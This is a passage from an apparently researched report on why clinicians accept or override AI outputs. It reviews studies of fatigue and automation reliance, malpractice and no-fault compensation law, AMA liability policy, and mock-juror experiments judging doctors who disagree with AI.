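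The hospital gave its radiologists at least 24 hours of rest before a night shift, and they had fewer reports to read per hour at night. Both could have prevented errors. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the senior radiologists may have checked less thoroughly as they tired. A senior radiologist reviewing a junior's draft is in much the same position as a doctor reviewing a tool's draft. If the senior radiologists let more errors through at 5 a.m., the correction rate would also fall. The study cannot separate better drafts from weaker checking, because it treated the reviewers' approved version as correct.

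### A night without sleep

None of these studies measured what tired clinicians do when a tool is wrong. Searches of the medical database PubMed found no study from 2025 or 2026 that relates clinicians' acceptance of wrong outputs to the hour of their shift or nights on call. The most direct test found is a 2011 experiment with engineering students, by the Berlin laboratory that ran the space-capsule experiments.

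Thirty-two students used the capsule simulation in two sessions a week apart. One ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half the students had the day session first. In each session, an automated aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults. In the second session it then gave its first wrong diagnosis, so 16 students encountered the error during the day and 16 at night.

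| | By day | After more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Share of the necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |

The sleepy students checked more and were less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis, the opposite of what the common claim predicts. The extra three seconds are weak evidence by themselves, since sleepy people do most things more slowly. I find the extra readings more convincing, because tiredness alone would not make someone click on more gauges.

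During the day, the seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened only 61.5% of the readings they needed to test it, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. In the laboratory's earlier experiment, most of those who made this error had opened every reading but failed to take it in. In this experiment the usual problem was an incomplete check, and sleepy students checked more thoroughly.

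The researchers explain this by *compensatory control*, a theory that tired people protect their most important task by working harder and neglecting less important ones. The students did rate their effort higher at night. They also had to click an icon whenever it appeared, to confirm a radio connection, and at night they became slower at this as the session went on, even with the aid's help. The researchers add that people who have lost sleep may take fewer risks, and that checking may have helped the students stay awake.

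The effect of lost sleep on risk-taking is uncertain. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which people who had long cut their sleep short by choice made riskier decisions than normal sleepers. A doctor who has slept badly for weeks may be more like them than like students who stayed up once for an experiment.

The experiment was also small. If sleep made no difference, a gap as wide as 7 against 1 would still occur in about 4 of every 100 such experiments. The students who met the error at night had all done the day session first, and those who met it by day had all done the night session first. This order could have contributed to the gap, although it cannot easily explain the extra readings, which the researchers compared within the same students.

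Even if the effect is real, it might not appear on a busy ward. The capsule had about one fault every six or seven minutes, which left time for a full check. The researchers suggest that the extra care may appear mainly when workload is low, because people then most need something to keep them awake. They had also told the students that the aid could be wrong and that they should check it, whereas a doctor may have heard such a warning only once, in a training session two years ago. Each student also saw only one wrong diagnosis.

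Compensating for fatigue on one task also leaves less effort for others. The students could respond late to a radio signal without harming anyone, but in an emergency department the less urgent task is often the care of another patient. A tired doctor who checks one X-ray carefully may leave a blood result unread for an hour.

The more automated version of the aid diagnosed faults and also carried out repairs, and students who used it worked as fast at night as by day. When the researchers removed the aid for the last part of the session, these students had more trouble managing alone at night than by day. Doctors could have the same problem if their hospital's computers failed at 5 a.m., even if they had checked the tool carefully until then.

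### Early morning without sleep loss

Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulation in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* to separate the effect of the early hour from that of going a long time without sleep. Their 49 participants came in at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. and did not have to stay up beforehand. Before the aid's first wrong diagnosis, the 5 a.m. group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often than the 5 p.m. group. The 5 a.m. group also took more steps to test that diagnosis than they had taken with a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group did not.

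The extra checking did not make participants more accurate. The share of their repair orders that were correct was 0.89 when the aid was right and 0.17 when it was first wrong, with no significant difference between morning and afternoon. They had about an hour of training, compared with four hours and a test for the Berlin students, so many may not have known what the readings meant. With accuracy so low in both groups, a benefit from checking would also have been hard to detect. In the formula, v rose, but h was too low for the increase to improve accuracy.

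Lost sleep can also change what people look at without changing how much they check. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, people who had lost a night's sleep used as much information as before. But when they chose between possible gains, they relied less on information that identifies the best option and more on information that identifies an acceptable one. A doctor who did the same might open as many images as usual at 4 a.m. but stop looking for an alternative once the tool's diagnosis seemed good enough.

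Clegg and colleagues also had participants do several tasks at once, including watching for a red light. When the main task was hard, participants noticed 85% of the lights in the afternoon and 64% at 5 a.m. Their performance on the other tasks hardly declined. This fits the idea that tired people keep up with tasks that seem important and neglect minor ones. Tired clinicians would then be most at risk of omission errors. In the capsule, by contrast, an alarm announced every fault.

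### Advice that people cannot check

An experiment on advice from other people suggests the opposite. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016) asked 96 students to estimate distances between European cities, showed them another person's estimate, and let them revise their own. Forty-six of the students had gone 24 hours without sleep. The researchers described the two advisers as ranked 7th and 52nd out of 100 for accuracy.

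| | Rested | No sleep for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the better adviser | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Weight given to the weaker adviser | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Weight given to advice overall | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The sleepless students gave advice significantly more weight overall, mostly because they relied more on the weaker adviser. The difference in reliance on the better adviser could be due to chance. The students knew which adviser they were hearing from each time, so they had not confused the two.

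By the rough formula applied earlier to the pathologists, neither group gave the weaker adviser too much weight. That adviser's estimates were off by 55% on average, and the students' own first estimates by 52% for the sleepless and 46% for the rested. The best weights for the adviser would therefore be about 0.47 for the sleepless students and 0.41 for the rested, and both groups gave it less than that. However, the sleepless students improved less with this adviser, by 4.7 percentage points compared with 8.3, although this difference too could be due to chance. With the better adviser, they caught up, and both groups' final estimates were off by about 23%.

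Häusser and colleagues suggest that people who have lost sleep are less confident and rely on advice to cope, or that they find it harder to resist influence. The researchers measured neither, and the advice in their study came from people, not machines.

The most important difference from the capsule experiment may be that these students could not check the advice and could only decide how much to believe it. The capsule students had gauges and were told to consult them. If this explains the conflicting results, lost sleep makes people less sure of themselves, so they check advice when they can and defer to it when they can't. A tired doctor might then look harder at an X-ray labelled "normal" but accept a sepsis score that nobody can check in the time available. No experiment found for this report has compared the two situations directly.

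### Many decisions in a row

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shift went on and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. The usual interpretation is that writing a prescription is quicker and easier than explaining to a patient why they don't need one. Accepting a tool's output is often the easiest option too, so clinicians might also check outputs less as they tire.

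Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, argue that much of this research is weak. Afternoon patients may differ from morning patients, and researchers who see the data before choosing their hypotheses can find many patterns that resemble fatigue. To avoid the second problem, they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. Nurses answered the calls and rated how urgently each caller needed care.

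One comparison used the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped. Morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and taken four. The calls reached them in an essentially random order, so both groups dealt with similar patients. The other comparison set calls taken just before a break against those taken just after. Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of problem, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

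Neither prediction held. In all the main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. In an earlier set of calls, ratings changed with the time of day in a way that resembled decision fatigue, but the mix of patients also changed. The study does not rule out weaker effects or effects in other settings, such as a night in an emergency department, which may be more tiring than six hours of phone calls. It also examined nurses' own habits rather than their use of a tool's outputs. Still, if hours of making decisions do not push nurses towards their own default, separate evidence is needed to show that they push clinicians towards a machine's.

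### A tool that does not tire

Some studies show that a tool can compensate for a clinician's fatigue. In *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reanalysed two randomised trials with 1,780 colonoscopies in Wuhan. They compared how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, early and late in each morning or afternoon session. One AI system detected possible polyps on the screen. Another monitored how fast the doctor withdrew the instrument and how well they viewed the bowel while doing so.

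| | Adenoma found, early | Adenoma found, late |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Polyp detection only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Withdrawal monitoring only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| All patients with AI | 23.0% | 22.1% |

Without AI, doctors found adenomas less than half as often late in a session as early in one, while with AI the overall rate hardly changed. Patients were randomly assigned to have AI or not, so the benefit is well supported, and it was larger late in a session than early. They were not randomly assigned to a time of day, and fewer of the late patients had come for routine screening, but this was true with and without AI.

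Tiredness alone may not explain the decline. Lu and colleagues note that doctors miss some polyps because they fail to recognise them on the screen, and others because they hurry and never bring them into view. A polyp detection system can help only with the first kind. In patients who had only that system, the rate still fell by over ten percentage points, although the drop was not statistically significant. If the drop was real, haste was part of the problem late in a session.

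The steady detection rate with AI doesn't show whether tired doctors checked the AI well or followed it blindly. The study counted adenomas that doctors found and confirmed, so it measured how much the AI helped when it was right, not what doctors did when it was wrong. Measuring that would require knowing which adenomas the software missed and whether doctors found fewer of them as the session went on. A doctor who had stopped searching by four o'clock and looked only at the spots the software marked could still have a good detection rate.

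## What malpractice law makes of following or overriding a tool

Fear of a lawsuit, unlike tiredness or lack of time, can make doctors follow an output they already doubt, because overriding it seems legally riskier. Whether it is riskier depends mostly on negligence law, which British and American courts apply to most claims over medical mistakes.

A patient who claims negligence must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused them harm of a foreseeable kind. The duty is rarely in dispute once treatment has begun.

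The emergency doctor clearly owed a duty of care to the man with the cough. The dispute would be over whether a reasonably competent emergency doctor would have found the opacity behind his heart. Even if the man proved that, the claim could fail on causation if the cancer had already spread too far for finding it that evening to help. If the opacity turned out to be an old scar, he would have no harm to claim for, however carelessly the doctor had looked.

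Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, explain how English courts decide whether a doctor met the standard of care. Under the *Bolam* case of 1957, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. Since the later *Bolitho* case, the court must also be satisfied that this opinion has a logical basis. If many responsible emergency doctors only glance at films the tool labels "normal", a doctor who does the same has a defence. A judge could still reject the practice as illogical if, for example, the manufacturer had warned that the tool often misses lesions behind the heart.

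The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it would be expected to prevent. His test resembles the rule p × h × L > c. But medical cases depend more on what other doctors do, so a doctor can check too little by that rule and still meet the standard of care.

### Standard and unusual advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered how these principles apply to doctors who use AI. A doctor is liable only if a departure from the standard of care injures the patient. The table applies that rule to eight cases, assuming that the right treatment always works and the wrong one always injures the patient.

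| Tool's advice | Is the advice right? | Doctor follows it | Doctor overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | No injury | Injury and liability |
| Standard care | No | Injury but no liability | No injury |
| Unusual care | Yes | No injury | Injury but no liability |
| Unusual care | No | Injury and liability | No injury |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases: when the tool correctly recommends standard care and the doctor overrides it, and when the tool wrongly recommends unusual care and the doctor follows it. In both, the doctor would be just as liable without the tool. The law in this form therefore gives doctors a reason to stick to standard care, whatever the tool recommends. According to Radiology Business, Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way to use AI is to confirm current practice. Patients then miss out on better care whenever the tool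 is right to recommend something unusual.

The law may change. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues' prediction that courts will accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual care well before they hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. In the table, the first change would remove only the liability in the bottom row. Doctors could then still be liable for overriding the tool but never for following it, which would give them a stronger legal reason to accept its outputs than they have now.

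The distinction between standard and unusual care is easier to apply to treatments than to images. An unusual dose is easy to recognise, but "normal" and "suspicious" are both ordinary readings of an X-ray. A court has to decide whether a competent reader would have seen the abnormality, and the patient's lawyer can cite the tool's flag as evidence. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that mock jurors also tend to side with the patient more often when the AI flagged what the radiologist missed.

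### Could the law make doctors defer?

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, fear that malpractice law could eventually lead to diagnosis by machines alone. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than doctors at a diagnosis, courts will treat its use as the standard of care. Hospitals could then begin replacing specialists such as radiologists. They expect radiologists' salaries to fall first, which would reduce the incentive to replace them for a while. In the longer run, demand for radiologists could shrink to near zero, and medical students who care about salary would choose other specialties, which might leave few people able to tell when the machine was wrong.

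The argument starts from the claim that AI will be better than doctors. This already seems true of some narrow tasks, such as reading the chest films in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes an August 2026 viewpoint article in the medical journal JAMA, which makes the much broader claim that AI alone is likely to do better at cognitive medical work than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. Its writers include the head of an AI health company and a venture capitalist, who may profit if people believe this. A court would in any case need evidence about patients like the one who sued, since a tool's performance can vary greatly between hospitals.

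Better tools also do not automatically become the legal standard. Under *Bolam*, a doctor who reads scans without AI has a defence as long as a responsible body of colleagues does the same. *Bolitho* allows a judge to reject that practice, so the law could, but need not, change before the profession does. Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, however accurate an AI is, doctors have a duty to rely on it only if their institution has endorsed it and they can see enough of how it works to judge the case in front of them.

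Obeying a tool is harder to justify than using one. A doctor can take the output seriously and still override it. In an invented example, a doctor and a tool disagree on 100 scans, and the tool is right on 70 of them. A doctor who always defers gets 70 right, and one who never defers gets 30. A third doctor overrides the tool on only 20 scans and is right on 15 of those. The tool is right on 65 of the other 80, so this doctor gets 80 right, ten more than under a rule that required every doctor to defer.

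Courts would have trouble seeing this, because the third doctor's five bad overrides could lead to lawsuits but the 15 good ones would not. If the tool was known to be right in 70% of disagreements, those five overrides might look reckless to a jury. Judges could therefore come to treat overriding as suspect even where it helps patients overall, and doctors might expect this long before any court had ruled on it.

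A commenter on Equitable Growth argues that doctors cannot disappear from diagnosis, because people define the diagnostic categories and later judge whether a diagnosis was correct. That is a good reason to think some doctors will remain, but a hospital could check a small sample of diagnoses without having a radiologist read every scan. EU data-protection law may be a stronger obstacle to removing doctors, since it restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

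Froomkin and colleagues want to change the standard of care to require doctors' meaningful participation. "Meaningful" would need a careful definition, because a signature on every report would not be enough. Even opening the image might not be enough, as some students in the capsule experiment showed.

### The cost of overriding a flag

Suppose software flags a bleed on a CT scan of a patient's head, but the doctor sees only a harmless calcium deposit. The doctor can override the flag and send the patient home, or order a second scan. The expected legal cost of overriding is

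(chance of a missed bleed) × (chance of a suit) × (chance of losing) × (damages)

The figures in this example are invented. A missed bleed does $1 million of harm. Of the patients with a missed bleed, 20% sue, and half of those win damages equal to the harm. A second scan would reveal any bleed in time to prevent the harm. It costs the patient and the insurer $500 and takes $5 worth of the doctor's time.

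| Chance of a missed bleed | Expected legal cost of overriding | Expected harm to the patient | Full cost of a second scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $505 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $505 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $100 | $505 |

In the first two rows, the scan is worth its cost, and fear of lawsuits leads the doctor to the right decision. In the last row, the scan costs $505 and prevents only $100 of harm. A doctor who considered only their own costs would still order it, because it takes $5 of their time and avoids $10 of legal risk. Such a doctor would order a second scan whenever the chance of a bleed was above 1 in 20,000, although the scan isn't worth its full cost until the chance reaches about 1 in 2,000.

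Between those two points, the doctor follows a flag that they believe is wrong, and other people pay for the scan. This is a form of *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the mock-jury research, told Bettelheim that he was concerned about this practice. Doctors who care about their patients can have the same problem, because the patient's interest is also a reason to order the scan when an insurer pays for most of it.

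However, a second scan is itself a check, so a doctor who orders too many is checking too much. Fear of liability leads doctors to accept a flag without checking it only when accepting it means acting on it directly, for example by giving a drug.

The flag can change the doctor's decision even if it gives no new information about the patient. If overriding a flag raises the chance of losing a lawsuit from 30% to 60%, the expected legal cost doubles, although the patient is no more likely to have a bleed.

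A "normal" output can have the opposite effect and help a doctor defend a decision not to investigate further. Suppose the doctor sees something faint on a scan that the tool has labelled "normal". It is the middle of the night, and a second scan means waking a colleague who will object, which the doctor would pay $50 to avoid. If the chance of losing a lawsuit over a missed bleed is 50%, a doctor who considers only their own costs will order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 2,000. If the label lowers the chance of losing to 30%, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,200.

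Now suppose the chance of a bleed is 1 in 1,500, even after taking the tool's label into account. The doctor would have ordered the scan if the legal risk had stayed at 50%, but doesn't order it because the label lowers that risk. The expected harm is about $667 and the scan would have cost $550 in all, so the patient misses a scan worth having. The doctor has accepted the label uncritically without being careless in the ordinary sense.

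How much a "normal" label protects a doctor in court depends on whether other doctors would have spotted the tool's error. The label is a weak defence if most competent doctors would have seen the bleed. But if experienced doctors also fail to spot the error, Holm and colleagues point out, a patient will find it very hard to prove negligence. A doctor often cannot know in advance which situation applies.

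The example also treats damages as the doctor's own loss, although insurance usually pays them. Doctors may instead fear the time, stress and damage to their reputation that a lawsuit brings. Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year* reports a survey in which 1.8% of US physicians said in 2024 that they had faced a lawsuit in the past year. If every doctor had an independent 1.8% risk each year, about 42% would face a lawsuit within 30 years. In the survey, 45.2% of physicians aged 55 and over had faced one at some point. The figures vary by specialty, from 8.9% of endocrinologists to 53.1% of general surgeons, and they cover malpractice claims of all kinds.

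### The fear of following

Doctors can also fear being sued for following an output that turns out to be wrong. The bottom row of Price and colleagues' cases gives them reason to, as do some newer rules. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, has objected to a federal nondiscrimination rule that can penalise doctors who rely on algorithms with discriminatory results. The AMA acknowledges in *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* that the final rule is much more permissive than an earlier proposal, but still calls it concerning.

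This fear has not kept doctors away from AI altogether. The AMA (2026) found that 81% of physicians used it professionally, up from 38% in 2023. The most common uses were summarising research and writing clinical notes, where an error may be less likely to injure a patient directly than in diagnosis. When the AMA asked which regulatory actions would increase trust and adoption, clear rules on liability came first. This suggests that doctors care about liability, but it does not measure how often they have rejected a particular output out of fear.

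The two fears are compatible, because doctors can choose whichever option they expect to be easier to defend. Ordering a scan after a flag is easy to defend, and so is refusing an unusual dose. If this is right, fear of liability should make doctors accept more flags and reject more unusual treatments. A study that measured only how often doctors agree with a tool could find no effect because the two changes cancelled out.

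### Blame for systems that clinicians do not control

Some critics call clinicians "liability sinks" for AI, meaning that they absorb the legal responsibility for other people's mistakes. Bettelheim reports a related argument that Patil and colleagues made in the journal JAMA Health Forum in 2025. They argued that people shift too much responsibility to the human operator because they see that person as controlling the technology. People consistently judged physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

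Holm and colleagues describe a junior doctor treating a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. She follows the department's guideline and consults a new AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% chance of condition A, a 13% chance of condition B, and an 11% chance of several others combined. Condition A fits the symptoms, so she starts the treatment for it. The patient has one of the unlikely conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous.

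By ordinary principles, the doctor is negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. But her employer told her to use the system and trust it, and gave her little time to question it. Holm and colleagues compare overruling the system to overruling a senior colleague's advice over the phone. They think doctors in such situations are likely to rely on AI too much, and that in most cases this should not count as negligence. They make an exception for a doctor who blithely follows obviously flawed advice.

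The case for shifting some of the blame away from the doctor is strongest when only others could have found the problem. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites an independent test in which the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed sepsis in 67% of the patients who had it. A doctor on a ward could hardly have worked that out from their own patients, but the manufacturer or the hospital could have measured it.

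On the other hand, the doctor is often the only person who can catch an error before it reaches the patient. If doctors were never liable for following a tool, they would have one less reason to check its output. In October 2026, the AMA published guidance on AI that performs clinical functions with some independence. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the guidance recommends assigning accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. Under that principle, the emergency doctor might be accountable for not opening the X-ray, the hospital for allowing ten seconds to read it, and the manufacturer for not disclosing that the tool misses lesions behind the heart.

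Patients who try to sue the manufacturer also face obstacles. Holm and colleagues explain that *product liability* lets people claim for harm from a defective product without proving negligence, but some courts may not count software as a product. In Britain, a producer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Most importantly, a single error does not make a tool defective. Suppose two AI systems each identify 97% of patients with a dangerous cancer, but miss different patients. If one system misses a patient whom the other would have caught, that doesn't prove it is the worse system.

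Holm and colleagues conclude that if AI makes fewer mistakes than doctors, fewer patients will come to harm, but those who do may find it harder to get compensation. The doctor can say that it was reasonable to follow a very accurate system, and the manufacturer can say that no system is perfect.

### Compensation without fault

Holm and colleagues propose *no-fault compensation*, under which a patient receives money for an unexpected harmful outcome of treatment without having to prove that anyone was negligent. The patient with chest pain would qualify because the treatment caused an unexpected injury. Nobody would have to establish why the AI erred or whether another doctor would have followed it.

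New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974. Injured patients cannot sue for damages, but can claim for an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given their health at the time. Claims handlers collect the evidence, and patients can appeal against the decision. General taxation and a levy on workers pay for the scheme. From 1992 to 2005, patients had to show that there had been a medical error. Since the government removed that requirement, more injured patients have received compensation, and the cost has risen.

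That cost is the most common reason other countries don't adopt a no-fault scheme. A scheme also has to define which outcomes are unexpected and how serious an injury must be to qualify, which can be as hard to settle as negligence. If a patient with advanced cancer dies after a missed finding, for example, someone still has to decide what difference the error made, because the patient might well have died anyway.

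Critics also argue that doctors will take less care if nobody can sue them. Removing that threat could either reduce or increase uncritical acceptance. A doctor who no longer feared a lawsuit would have less reason to order pointless scans or use a "normal" label as cover, but also less reason to check. Holm and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the fund pays patients and can then recover money from manufacturers whose design was at fault. Patients could still sue a doctor whose decision to follow the AI was a clear breach of duty. That would keep the deterrent for the worst cases, though doctors would still have to guess what counts as a clear breach.

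### The law at the end of 2026

Experts told Bettelheim in November 2026 that there were few established precedents on how AI might change malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Most of the predictions above therefore rest on lawyers' reasoning from general principles, and a few prominent rulings could change them.

The AMA has been asking for new laws. In 2023, according to HIT Consultant, it held that physicians' liability for using AI should be limited and follow existing legal approaches. In October 2026, it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make one party pay for another's legal losses.

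NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates went further on 9 November, calling for laws that protect physicians from liability when they decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. The new policy also places liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor when a defective product harms a patient. The AMA wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

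These proposals serve the interests of the AMA's members, and they would have mixed effects on checking. Full protection for overriding a flag would remove the legal risk of doing so in the CT example. Doctors would lose the legal reason to order a wasteful scan when the chance of a bleed is 1 in 10,000, but also to order a valuable one when the chance is 1 in 100. The effect would depend largely on whether the protection covered careless overrides. Making vendors pay for defective tools would reduce doctors' legal risk from following an output, but doctors could still be liable for the ordinary errors of a tool that works as well as its maker promised.

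In the United States, malpractice law is mostly state law, so a doctor's risk depends partly on location. California, for example, limits damages for losses such as pain and suffering, and an AMA economist considers this the likely reason for the state's relatively low insurance premiums. States that want special rules for AI may also face federal opposition. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the White House considers too burdensome.

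The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 2026, counts software as a product, which removes one of the obstacles that Holm and colleagues describe. According to Cognizant, companies that build AI into medical devices or apps will have the liabilities of a manufacturer. Patients will still have to show that the tool was defective, and the directive does not stop them from suing the doctor or hospital for negligence.

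## How jurors judge disagreement with a tool and how clinicians respond

Fear of a lawsuit can make clinicians accept more wrong outputs only under two conditions. Overriding a tool must be legally riskier than following it, or clinicians must at least believe it is. That belief must also change their decisions. Because there are few court rulings, researchers have tested the first condition by asking members of the public to judge doctors in invented lawsuits. They have studied the second much less, and the experiment that comes closest to testing it analysed only five radiologists.

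### Who gets the blame for a harmful dose

The eight cases that Price and colleagues set out imply that a doctor is safest giving standard care, whatever the tool recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether ordinary people agree. In March 2020, they asked American adults to read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed her.

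Each participant read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. The researchers excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished because they failed comprehension questions, but the results were similar with everyone included.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited 248 physicians from German university hospitals. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so physicians' views matter there in roughly the way jurors' views matter in the United States.

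| AI's recommendation and doctor's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

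(The paper prints the second figure for German physicians as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI. In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, a difference of 1.22 points. The difference was the same for the unusual dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68 points. The American participants gave doctors more credit for agreeing with the AI than for following normal practice, even though the unusual dose was five times the normal one.

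This contradicts the prediction that doctors protect themselves by rejecting unusual advice. In 2020, people judged a doctor who accepted such advice slightly more favourably than one who rejected it, and in 2023 the two ratings did not differ significantly in any of the three groups. People most clearly penalised doctors for rejecting standard advice, which left them with neither the AI nor normal practice as a defence.

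Tobia and colleagues also point out that the AI's advice was wrong for the patient in the two versions where the doctor accepted it, and right in the two where the doctor rejected it. People were more forgiving of a doctor who followed bad advice than of one who ignored good advice. If real jurors do the same, doctors have some legal protection when they make an error by following a tool's advice.

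The penalty for rejecting standard advice from AI may be smaller than the first experiment suggested. Between 2020 and 2023, the gap between Americans' ratings of doctors who accepted such advice and doctors who rejected it shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the gap would grow as AI became more common, because people tend to find common behaviour reasonable. But the two questionnaires worded the question differently, so people may not have become more tolerant of doctors who disagree with AI.

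The German physicians were generally more lenient than the American public, and their lowest average, 5.31, was well above the middle of the scale. They also rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. But Tacconelli and colleagues acknowledge that physicians at university hospitals may judge differently from court-appointed experts.

### A finding that the tool flagged and the radiologist missed

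Choosing a dose is a deliberate decision, whereas a radiologist who misses a brain bleed may never have seen it. Researchers at Brown University studied this kind of error in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 others read about one who had missed a cancer. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted those who answered no as siding with the patient.

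The researchers divided each set of participants into five groups. One group read a version without AI. In the other versions, the AI either missed the abnormality too or flagged it. Some participants also learned either that 1% of the AI's "normal" results were wrong (its *false omission rate*) or that 50% of its flags were wrong (its *false discovery rate*).

| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
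|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% of "normal" results wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, 50% of flags wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but people judged it more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggested in an interview with AJMC (2026) that people overestimate AI's accuracy and therefore expect more of a radiologist who has it.

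*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows it has happened, probably adds to this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it themselves. A lawyer can always point it out at trial and, if the AI flagged it, can add that the AI had also shown it to the radiologist.

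Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. They seem to have concluded that the AI was unreliable and the radiologist could reasonably disagree with it. The researchers similarly suggest that hearing about the AI's imperfection made people more forgiving of human error too. The participants' reaction is understandable, but it isn't obviously good reasoning. If half the flags are correct, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist looks at it, which is a strong reason to look very carefully.

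Disclosing the error rates made less difference in the cancer case, at 7.1 and 5.6 percentage points. If the five groups were about equal in size, chance could easily explain those differences. The effect of disclosure is therefore well supported for the brain bleed but uncertain for the cancer.

In these results, an AI's mistaken "normal" label gave a radiologist who made the same mistake little legal cover by itself. The label helped considerably in the brain-bleed case when participants learned that the AI's "normal" results were almost always right, and only 34% then sided with the patient. A hospital that buys a tool with very few misses may therefore also give its doctors a better defence for the misses that remain.

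### Reading the scan twice

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI flag can reduce the penalty by showing that they considered the scan carefully. A team from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall tested this with 282 mock jurors in a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. In the scenario, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a patient with a suspected stroke had a CT scan to rule out bleeding. The AI flagged a bleed, but the radiologist missed it. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury.

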